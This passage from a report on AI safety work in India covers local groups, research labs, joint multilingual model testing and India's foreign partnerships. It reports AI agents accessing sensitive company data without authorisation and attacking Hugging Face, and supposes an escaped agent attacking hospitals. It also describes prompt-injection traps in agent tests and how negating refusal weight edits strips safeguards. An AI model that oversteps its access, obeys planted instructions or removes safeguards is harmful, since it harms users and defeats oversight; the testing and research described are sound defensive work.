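Aditya Raj tried to set up a longer training program. He had founded a student group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala for effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers. AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)* advertised his free online course for the summer of 2025, which had eight weeks of lessons and a two-week project. Raj planned to follow it with an in-person research fellowship and then help with writing papers. In *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, his proposal on the funding website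 Manifund, he asked for at least $6,710, mostly for video calls and other software, but he raised nothing there. Volunteers could still have taught the course, but there is no public sign that the fellowship took place.

New groups keep starting. In mid-2026 Mann Acharya launched one for researchers, builders, investors and policy people in Gujarat, which he introduced in *SAGA*.

### Fellowships and laboratories

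Impact Academy, which runs AI safety fellowships, has organised or supported several of the larger efforts. It incubated Axiom Futures, which began a two-month research fellowship in June 2024. Fellows worked full time with mentors from foreign safety laboratories and received a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a week in London. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* advertised an online course of 8 to 10 weeks for students and young professionals. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* advertised three to six months of funded work for people from any country. Those fellows would work in person at leading safety organisations, so an Indian who won a place would probably have to leave India.

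Impact Academy's leaders also work closely with the Secure AI Futures Lab (SAFL) in Delhi, which appears to be the most active Indian group now. In *Project Associate*, a job advertisement from December 2025, SAFL describes itself as a hub for research expertise on the safe development of advanced AI in India and South Asia. It runs workshops and makes some grants, though it is unclear who pays for them.

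Lossfunk, a Bangalore laboratory, studies how intelligence works in living things and machines. Safety is not its purpose, so it is more adjacent to the alignment community than part of it, though someone with an alignment question might be happy there. It offers year-long fellowships, student internships and six-week residencies. Its charter describes a non-commercial home for independent researchers, who usually stay for 6 to 24 months before moving on to a company, a graduate school or a startup. Twenty people signed up for *Beyond the Black Box*, a talk it hosted to introduce interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers.

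Two other teams publish technical work. Redarc Labs' *Grant to establish an AI safety lab and fellowship from India* describes two researchers in Delhi, Shivam Dubey and Manan Wadhwa, who study how models behave under attack. Pratinav Seth leads a larger team at Lexsi Labs that works on training models to behave safely.

| Group | Where | People | Money | Latest public activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
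| Axiom Futures | Bangalore and online | Not stated | Impact Academy incubated it | Programmes for 2024–25 |
| AI Safety India | Online | Aimed for over 100 students | Volunteers | A post by Raj in April 2026, on dairy farming |
| Secure AI Futures Lab | Delhi | 373 on the list for one hackathon | Not stated | Hackathon, August to October 2026 |
| Redarc Labs | Delhi | 2 researchers and 6 trainees | Their own earnings, and a promise of $800 | Fundraising in 2026 |
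| Lexsi Labs | India and Paris | More than 6 researchers and 10 interns | Not stated | Work on selective refusal |

### Two pieces of technical work

Most of Redarc's output so far is workshop papers, which usually get lighter review than full conference papers. One of them, *Toxin Feature Hierarchy in ESM-2*, is about a language model trained on proteins instead of sentences. ESM-2 learned by guessing missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and picked up patterns that distinguish different kinds of protein in the process.

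Researchers can look for such a pattern by giving a model 1,000 toxins and 1,000 harmless proteins, recording the activity inside it, and training a simple program to tell the two groups apart from that activity alone. If the program also correctly sorts proteins it has never seen, the model must represent something close to "toxin", and the researchers can look for narrower categories, such as snake venoms. A company could use the pattern to flag a suspicious request before the model answers. But anyone with a copy of the model could try to strengthen the pattern to design a better toxin, so researchers doing this kind of safety work need to take some care over what they publish.

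A second Redarc paper, *Loss Landscape Response to Adversarial Perturbation Is Architecture-Dependent*, found that a model's design affects how it responds to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny input changes meant to cause errors. If that holds up, a defence that works on one design may fail on another, and testers would have to check each design separately.

Seth's recent work at Lexsi includes C-ΔΘ, a method for making a model refuse one kind of request without changing its other behaviour. Ordinary refusal training adjusts the whole model and can make it refuse harmless questions too. Seth describes C-ΔΘ as "circuit-level selective refusal via weight arithmetic". A circuit is the small part of a network that does a particular job, and weight arithmetic means adding and subtracting the model's parameters.

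In general, weight arithmetic works like this. An engineer trains a copy of the model to refuse, say, requests for malware, and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The differences, Δθ, record what the training changed. She then adds them back to the original model, but only inside the circuit:

θ′ = θ + α(m × Δθ)

Here θ is a weight in the original model and θ′ is its new value. The mask m is 1 for weights in the circuit and 0 for the rest, and α sets the strength of the edit. If a weight was 0.40 before training and 0.46 after, a full-strength edit moves it to 0.46 if it belongs to the circuit and leaves it at 0.40 if it doesn't.

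To check the edit, an engineer would need to show that the model refuses more malware requests, still answers ordinary programming questions, and performs as well as before on other tasks. She would also have to consider setting α to −1, which changes the same weight to 0.34 and may make the model refuse less than it did before the edit. A company that publishes both its model and the differences has therefore shown people how to remove the safeguard.

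### From a reading group to a salary

A third-year engineering student in Bhopal who reads about deceptive AI and wants to work on the problem can take a free online course and then build a small project at a weekend hackathon. After that, she needs feedback on whether the project is any good.

The organisers of EA India, the national effective altruism group, wrote *What 300 conversations taught us about community building* after more than 300 one-on-one meetings, mostly with people aged 18 to 35. They think India has a surplus of technical talent, but that Indians miss opportunities because they lack research training. They recommend that credible senior people take on beginners for small projects with quick feedback.

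There are few experienced supervisors anywhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring needs, concluded that the field is good at producing young technical researchers but has too few senior ones to guide them. If Raj's course had taught 100 people and each supervisor could take five, India would have needed 20 supervisors for that one class. One of Axiom's research managers had finished his degree at IIT Bombay only two years before the fellowship began, and was also working for FAR AI, a foreign research organisation. Few established fields rely on supervisors that early in their careers, though he may well have been excellent.

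Money is also a difficulty. Dubey and Wadhwa of Redarc do internships to pay for some of their research. At $2 an hour, the $800 grant they have been expecting would rent one GPU for 400 hours, about 1% of the GPU time the IndiaAI Mission allocates to an average project. Public computing power could make a big difference to a group like theirs, though a two-person lab without university backing might struggle to get any.

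The student also needs an income. EA India's organisers say that an unconventional path takes at least two years to show even mild success. Many people in their twenties expect to support retired parents or younger siblings, and meanwhile their classmates' salaries rise. If she turned down a job paying Rs 12 lakh a year, two unpaid years would cost her family Rs 24 lakh in lost income. The organisers want recruiters to be honest about this from the start, because people who discover it halfway lose trust in whoever recruited them.

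The recruiter Jack and Jill advertised a *Research Engineer* job at an unnamed safety laboratory in Bangalore. The advertisement, now closed, asked for four to six years of professional experience. For people who prefer policy, a more realistic first step is the *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India*, a year of full-time work in New Delhi for recent graduates.

Most fellowships are in London or Berkeley, and Redarc's founders say that students in India often find them hard to reach. Some people do get there. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the British fellowship programme ERA, lists Anna Upreti, a research engineer at Sarvam AI, whose project is about how a model's beliefs about oversight shape its behaviour. Sarvam would gain a lot if she brought that knowledge back.

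Researchers who leave India can still work on alignment, and they may do more in London than in Delhi because the most capable models are built abroad. But the IndiaAI Safety Institute will need evaluators when it opens. Even 20 permanent research posts there would probably help a student in Bhopal more than another introductory course, since they would give her an employer to aim for.

A software worker from Bangalore attended a career bootcamp in June 2026 and wrote *First impressions of the EA / AI safety ecosystem*. The writer found the community unusually lively, but thought that people shared many opportunities in private conversations and that momentum was hard to keep up after the bootcamp. The writer also argued that the community had worked on diversity of race and gender, but much less on diversity of geography, class and university.

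### What was left after the summit

Safety groups prepared together for the February 2026 summit. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, on 4 February, was a session for organisations working in India to exchange information, and 107 people signed up. During the summit, SAFL held its *Hardware-Rooted AI Sovereignty Workshop* on how chips and data centres affect a country's control over its AI. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and the Geneva group INHR planned a panel called *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia* for 18 February. AI Safety Connect, whose Paris-based founders want India to become a testing centre, held discussions on coordination and technical safeguards, as Harsh Sharma reported in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*.

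AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, asked funders for $60,000 to hold a session on "AI crisis diplomacy", meaning how governments should respond together when an AI incident crosses borders. It planned to follow the session with calls to interested governments and a private memo. Its goal was three or four concrete proposals, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker.

According to AI Safety Asia (2026), the speakers at the 17 February session discussed a deepfake that damages relations between two countries before anyone can check it, and a cyberattack that spreads across borders. They concluded that AI evaluators in different countries need working lines of communication before a crisis. Joint tests would help, because a regulator is more likely to call someone she has already worked with. The next day, the group co-hosted a reception for the International AI Safety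 Report at the Canadian High Commission.

Its account of the session, dated 2 March, only two weeks afterwards, mentions no proposal and no government that took one up. Diplomats often work in private, so the session may still have led to something. But it listed no Indian officials as speakers, though an Indian ministry would have been the obvious partner for a session in Delhi.

SAFL has done more. It advertised a job on a contract ending in May 2026, three months after the summit, but the group continued past that date. In June, it and Apart Research, which organises safety research sprints, brought the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* to IIT Delhi. From August to October, it ran the *India Agentic AI Security Hackathon*, with gatherings in Delhi and Bengaluru. The event page lists 373 attendees, though such figures often include everyone who registered. The prizes were computing credits,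 mentoring and access to SAFL's offices, which are roughly the resources the student in Bhopal lacks.

### Are these imported priorities?

A critic could fairly say that this community imported its concerns from abroad. Its first courses used a British curriculum, many of its mentors work for foreign organisations, and it looks for funding on foreign websites. Aditya Arpitha Prasad coordinates alignment work in India with a grants programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity based in Britain. The community's vocabulary also came from abroad. Aditya Prasad, a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science, began his introductory talk *AI Safety* with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority.

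That is probably a mistake in an Indian lecture hall, or anywhere else. Someone who doubts that she owes much to people in the year 3000 may stop listening before the talk gets to AI. She doesn't need longtermism to worry about losing control of AI systems, because a loss of control in the next ten years would hurt her and her parents.

Alignment research may also draw graduates away from work on present harms, such as testing chatbots in Odia or investigating software that denies people food. The effect is very small, because there are only a few dozen alignment researchers and most of the state-funded safety projects already concern present harms.

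Some Indians with no obvious tie to effective altruism have similar worries. Pankaj Saran, a former ambassador who leads the strategic-affairs centre NatStrat, wrote the foreword to NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit*. He cited a call by more than 120,000 people to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and argued that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI powers. Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect told Business Standard that India could lead the middle powers in setting limits for everyone, including the United States and China. Balaraman Ravindran co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In June, he and Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India recorded *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* to dispute the idea that India had set frontier risks aside.

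The better reply is to do work that people elsewhere would not think of. SAFL built its autumn hackathon around AI agents in India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for services such as identity and payments. An entrant might test whether hidden text in a pension form could make an agent send the money to someone else. Researchers in London would recognise the experiment but would be unlikely to run it on an Indian pension form. The team at BITS Pilani took its question, how models behave when told about a test, from English-language research, but an English-only study would have missed part of the answer.

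## Which foreign governments and institutes does India work with?

India has technology partnerships with Britain, the United States and the European Union, but it does not belong to the international network through which government institutes test AI models together. Britain was its most visible partner on AI in late 2026, though the two governments do not seem to have published any plan for joint safety testing. One of India's more concrete arrangements is with the company Anthropic. In November 2026 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, was starting small experiments with Anthropic's Mythos model, which only selected organisations can use.

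### The network India has not joined

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the network's *Mission Statement* (2024). The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which had already been dropped from the titles of the summits.

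After the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still listed the same ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). India was not among them.

India did not sign the Seoul statement of intent that led to the network, but that probably isn't what prevents it from joining. Kenya is not among the signatories Mohanty and Bharadwaj list, yet it became a founding member six months later. Germany and Italy signed but are not members. The members describe themselves as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. India might therefore be able to join by giving this work to an existing body, as Singapore did with a university centre, without waiting for its own institute to open.

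According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, though India, the host, was not a member. By July they had finished their first guidance on best practice. It covers choosing what to measure, making results comparable, and getting the best performance out of a model, so that a low score reflects the model rather than a poor test. Indian evaluators can read the guidance, but India did not take part in agreeing it.

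### How the members test a model together

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A test of languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the language test, which worked like this:

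1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
2. They translated the prompts into nine languages, one of them Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, using its free testing software, Moonshot.
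4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
5. People at each institute judged the answers in one to three languages. If they disagreed with the third model, their verdict counted, and they wrote down why they disagreed.

Safeguards in the other languages were generally weaker than in English, but by no more than about 10 to 15%. In Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. A judge that looked only for the warning would have marked those answers as safe. Vij and colleagues caution that they ran the test once per language and had few human judges.

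*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) added Hindi for its test of agents. Each language had about 158 tasks, and the agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a request to email someone when two people in the address book had the same name. An agent failed if it fell for the trap or refused the innocent task.

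In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result for either agent in any language was about 57%. The two judge models disagreed with people in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that these automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part in checking Telugu or Hindi, where India could help most.

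Membership alone might not give India much influence, though. Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

They found none for Canada either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that the documents don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. India could reasonably ask to lead the part on Indian languages.

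### What a joint test needs, and what India has

Adan and colleagues count computing power, model access, test data, software, funding and lasting agreements among the things an evaluation depends on. A joint test also needs people, and sometimes secure premises. India has some of these already:

| Requirement | What it is for | What India has |
|---|---|---|
| Language staff | Translating prompts and judging answers | Researchers and native speakers at several universities, but no standing team |
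| Engineers | Running the models and finding faults in the test | Few experienced evaluators, and no permanent staff at the safety institute |
| Computing | Producing and scoring the answers | Over 45,000 GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission |
| Data and software | Making results comparable | Free tools such as Moonshot, and Indian benchmarks that mostly measure bias |
| Model access | Having something to test | Open-weight models, like everyone else, and CERT-In's limited use of Mythos |
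| Secure premises | Protecting unreleased models and dangerous findings | None that the safety institute has announced |
| Legal authority | Signing agreements and exchanging confidential results | A ministry that could sign, but an institute it has not formally set up |

The language test produced about 14,000 answers (699 prompts, ten languages, two models). The BITS Pilani team collected more than three times as many for its study of how models behave when told about a test, so computing is not the obstacle. Judging one language means reading about 1,400 answers, which would take one person about 47 hours at two minutes each.

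India has computing chips but lacks a permanent team. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

India has no power to demand a model, but that need not keep it out of joint tests, since most of the models in the published language, agent and cybersecurity tests were open. An agreement between institutes matters more, because it can settle who keeps the data, who may publish, and whom to tell first if a tester finds something alarming.

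### Britain

India and Britain launched a Technology Security Initiative in July 2024, under their national security advisers. AI is one of its seven areas, alongside subjects such as telecoms and semiconductors, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme to bring British AI*. The two governments also announced an India-UK Joint Centre for AI when Britain's then prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Mumbai in October 2025, according to Gandhi's (2025) *India, UK boost ties in defence, trade and education during Starmer's visit*. In Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race*, the British High Commissioner, Lindy Cameron, later described the centre as a way to build more inclusive AI, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from testing models.

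Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, arrived in India on 3 December 2026 for a five-day visit. He brought four pilot projects that pair British AI firms with Indian companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*. Three aim to make business more efficient. In the fourth, the British firm Disseqt AI will try out ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents at CRED, an Indian financial technology company. The governments also launched a hackathon for British and Indian students.

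Narayan told the news agency ANI that Britain would work with India and other countries on technical standards and on keeping AI under human control, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. He planned to do this through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. This is a sensible statement of intent, but he gave no timetable and did not mention joint tests.

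Six months earlier, he had signed a more specific memorandum in Canberra. Under it, the British and Australian safety institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, work together on evaluation methods and consider exchanging staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

Britain renewed a similar partnership with Canada in October, with regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and possible coordinated evaluations. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published the text as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. India does not appear to have an equivalent, and the obvious reason is that an agreement between institutes needs both to be open.

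A working Indian institute would remove that obstacle, but others would remain. Britain and Canada will share some sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. India is not a member, so it will probably receive less information than Canada does about threats such as a new way to use a model to attack a power grid.

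### America, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland

The institute hasn't opened, so none of these partners can have run a joint test with it. Their broader ties with India vary considerably.

India has had a technology partnership with the **United States** since January 2023, which the two governments renamed the TRUST initiative in February 2025. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the network but did not take part in the test of agents. The United States matters to India mainly because most of the leading developers are American, as Indian officials found when they wanted access to Mythos.

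India and the **European Union** set up a Trade and Technology Council in April 2022. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). If MeitY goes ahead with safety duties for the most powerful models, its officials could learn more from the AI Office than from the UK, because the AI Office has a law to enforce.

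**Singapore** ran the tests in Hindi and Telugu, so its institute has more experience testing AI safety in those languages than the Indian government. Its software and the prompts for the language test are public. **Japan** repeated the Japanese part of that test with a slightly different technical set-up to see whether the results changed. An Indian university could do the same for Telugu without a formal agreement.

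**Switzerland**, which will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, isn't a member of the network either. Its clearest link to India's safety work is that summit, which is the deadline for the usage data companies promised in New Delhi.

### Who gets to see Mythos

The companies' February pledge on multilingual testing does not give any Indian body early access to a model, nor does Anthropic's stated wish to work with the safety institute. Ministers' worries about banks led to the one known case of restricted access.

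Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from general release, saying it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told Indian banks to prepare a joint response to the threat.

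Indian officials raised the issue of Indian companies' access to Mythos in talks with the American government, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. In The Indian Express' *Risk posed by Mythos*, a source close to Anthropic said the company's talks with India were about protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic was also discussing with Washington how the American government could study the model, but it was not having that conversation with India.

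In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that four Indian agencies were understood to have access:

- CERT-In
- the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre
- the centre that protects critical infrastructure such as power stations
- the telecoms department's fraud-prevention platform

Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* gave a similar account and added that some IT companies might also have limited access. These reports seem to have been premature. In November, The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that CERT-In had only recently received access and had still been in contention for it in June. It is unclear whether the other three agencies have access.

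A senior official told The Indian Express that CERT-In was using small datasets to avoid exposing government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers. The Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes ministry sources as saying that "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

The caution is understandable because CERT-In had recently disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to sensitive data at Indian firms. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

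CERT-In is using Mythos to look for flaws in software, whereas the British and American institutes examine the models themselves. In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both institutes test their models and safeguards before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft also plans to share testing methods with other institutes through the network, which gives India a reason to join.

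CERT-In could still test Mythos without exposing any secrets. It could collect 50 old versions of programs, each with a serious flaw that engineers have since fixed, and count how many of the flaws the model finds. It would have to choose flaws that nobody has described in public, because the model might have read about the others during training. If Mythos found 20 and next year's model found 45, India would have its own measurement of how fast the danger was growing.

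## Where does India stand between the Western and Chinese agendas?

India has joined the American-led coalition on AI supply chains and depends on imported chips. But it also endorses AI statements alongside China and wants countries to settle international rules at the United Nations. Its commitments with the United States are becoming more specific, while those it shares with China have stayed general.

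### Three agendas

The American government wants other countries to build their AI on American technology, and it rejects binding international rules. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to promote exports of American AI as packages of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios presented these exports as a way for countries to become more independent. Brookings describes a programme in which partners run their own systems on American chips and cloud services while keeping sensitive data at home. American officials would also include a partner country's leading AI companies in the packages, which could help a firm like Sarvam find customers abroad. A country that buys a package controls its data, but the American government can change the export rules before the next shipment of chips.

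The European Union regulates AI through binding law. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk ones, and requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The law also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so an Indian firm offering a recruitment tool in Germany will have to comply whatever Indian law requires.

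In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. His government also published an action plan supporting open-source AI, a central role for the UN, and help for developing countries with infrastructure and training. Indian ministers say much the same. This overlap may make India more wary of the proposal, since both governments want to lead the developing countries.

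### What India has signed

India endorsed all of these texts:

| Text | Date | Did the US endorse it? | Did China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance | July 2025 | Not a member | Yes |
| Pax Silica Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
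| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Yes | No |

BRICS, which India chairs in 2026, is a group of large emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. At the group's 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, asked for help for developing countries, and defended each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws. India gives up nothing by supporting these positions, and they suit a government that has yet to decide what its own law will contain.

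Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, took a similar line on 7 July 2026 in Geneva, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he called for human oversight, respect for human rights and the prevention of misuse. He said developing countries had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could participate meaningfully in governing AI. He also called the Dialogue "not merely a forum but a deciding forum", which was optimistic because the General Assembly created it for discussion and gave it no power to make rules. IANS does not mention any rule that Singh wanted it to decide on.

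Less than two weeks earlier, India had endorsed a very different statement in Washington, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The American official Jacob Helberg presented it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over restrictions, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported that he told reporters "there's no ceiling to technology" and that 35 countries endorsed the text. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) included India among them.

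A government can want light rules and still want the UN to discuss them, so the two positions are compatible in principle. They will be harder to combine if the UN ever proposes a rule that American companies dislike.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI hardware depends on, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. It named Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and several other countries as partners but not India. According to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*, the omission raised fears that uncertainty over a trade deal was driving the Indian and US governments apart.

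Relations then improved, and India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, welcomed India as a "co-founder". The Free Press Journal's *India Joining 'Pax Silica' Will Shape 21st Century Order* (2026) reported him saying that the United States was ready to share trusted technologies. Vaishnaw expected the pact to help India build a chip industry.

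India has a practical reason to want suppliers other than China. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* estimates that China does about 60% of the world's mining and 90% of the processing, and makes 94% of permanent magnets. These figures match the usual estimates for rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and motors. China has suspended some of its export controls on such materials, but only until 10 January 2027.

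On 15 November India was one of ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which they agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a "shared endeavour". They want to keep sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, away from hostile buyers, and to protect the ports, power supplies and communications that AI depends on. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five proposed working groups:

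- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

None of these titles refers to testing models for dangerous abilities. American officials could even use the first group to object to India's planned AI law, particularly if MeitY proposed compulsory tests for American models. But members of Pax Silica can still have strict laws at home, as the EU, which joined in June, does.

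So far, the San Francisco Declaration gives India little it can use. Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the text includes no investment for India, no manufacturing contract and no automatic access to controlled technology. It also doesn't name China or list any prohibited suppliers. That could change. The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that the signatories want a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection. Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026) reported that Helberg planned to visit India from 5 to 7 December to advance the initiative.

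### When Washington and Beijing talk to each other

In late September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said that the two countries should not write the rules alone, and that India, as one of the leaders of the Global South, and other countries had to be part of the consultation, Ayush reported. Shrivastava also cited Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as reasons for regulation and guardrails.

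Shrivastava helps run a funding programme and does not speak for the foreign ministry, so his remarks are only weak evidence of government policy. They are consistent with what Singh had said in Geneva.

His objection is more convincing for some agreements than for others. If an American company's AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, American and Chinese officials would need to speak within minutes, and adding India to the call would only slow them down. But if the two governments agreed that companies could sell their most capable models only to approved buyers, an Indian bank might lose a tool for finding flaws in its software, and no Indian official would have had a say in the decision.

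India has rejected that kind of arrangement before. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, thinks AI is different. Asianet Newsable's *Jaishankar Warns of Unstable Equilibrium in Global Tech Landscape* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 3 December that there had been no "Alamogordo moment", a reference to the first atomic test. He also said the debate was no longer about closed technology and the regimes built on it. He is right about open models, which anyone can copy, but the American government still controls exports of advanced chips, and Anthropic chooses who can use Mythos.

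The talks also make India's commitments awkward. India signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi again, in Shenzhen. The United States was asking India to help keep AI technology away from hostile actors while it negotiated about AI with China, its main rival.

### Bridge, partner or hedger

Indian officials like the reading of India as a bridge for the Global South, and the best evidence for it is the New Delhi Declaration, which India negotiated and the United States, China and Russia all endorsed. Brookings also mentions a side event where two Indian think tanks brought the country's AI leaders together with representatives from Africa and Asia to look for useful applications. In November the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) announced more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI infrastructure across the Indo-Pacific.

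The United States and China did not need India to bring them together in September. India has a stronger case as a link between rich and poor countries, though in that role it has mostly offered declarations and examples to copy rather than testing tools.

Jaishankar's speech supports the view that India is a partner in the American camp. The technology partners he named were Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States, the Quad and Pax Silica, according to Mohan's *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar*. No Chinese-led body was among them. India has also long worried about Chinese equipment in its telecoms networks, and Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly border clash in 2020.

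At the same conference, Olaf Schulz of the Mercator Institute for China Studies argued that countries should not put the United States and China "in the same box", because China has a record of cyber operations and economic coercion. But he conceded that tariffs and uncertainty over access to frontier models had weakened Indian and European trust in the United States, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate*. The United States also left India out of Pax Silica at first, then called it a co-founder ten weeks later, which probably weakened Indian trust further.

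India hedges to preserve its autonomy, keeping up relations with rival powers so that none of them can coerce it. Financial Express reported that Krishnan described something like this in October, when he called for a "judicious mix" of measures to preserve India's strategic autonomy. Jaishankar told the December conference that countries would each find their own niche, so "we are not going to have too many models to emulate". In his own summary of the speech, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *India Must Leverage Its Diversity, Talent And Scale In Global Tech Race* (2026), he said countries would find their answers in stronger national capabilities and trusted international partnerships.

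Almost anything India does will fit the view that it is hedging between America and China. An agreement with either country can be read as a hedge against the other. To be useful, the view has to predict something that could turn out false, such as that India could drop any one supplier without serious damage.

### Chips, open models and standards

India fails that test on chips. The IndiaAI Mission uses imported GPUs, and the Financial Express warns that this exposes the country to foreign monopolies and supply-chain chokepoints. In July 2026 the government approved Rs 1,27,500 crore for the second phase of its semiconductor programme, about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. That money could eventually give India more choice, but chip factories take years to build, and the first ones are unlikely to make the most advanced AI chips.

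Pax Silica does not guarantee supplies either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with India on 15 November. By 27 November, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore and three of its neighbours as the United States tightened export controls, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). If a signatory as closely tied to the United States as Singapore can lose shipments within two weeks, India could too. Dependence on these supplies aligns India with the United States on hardware, whether or not its ministers want that.

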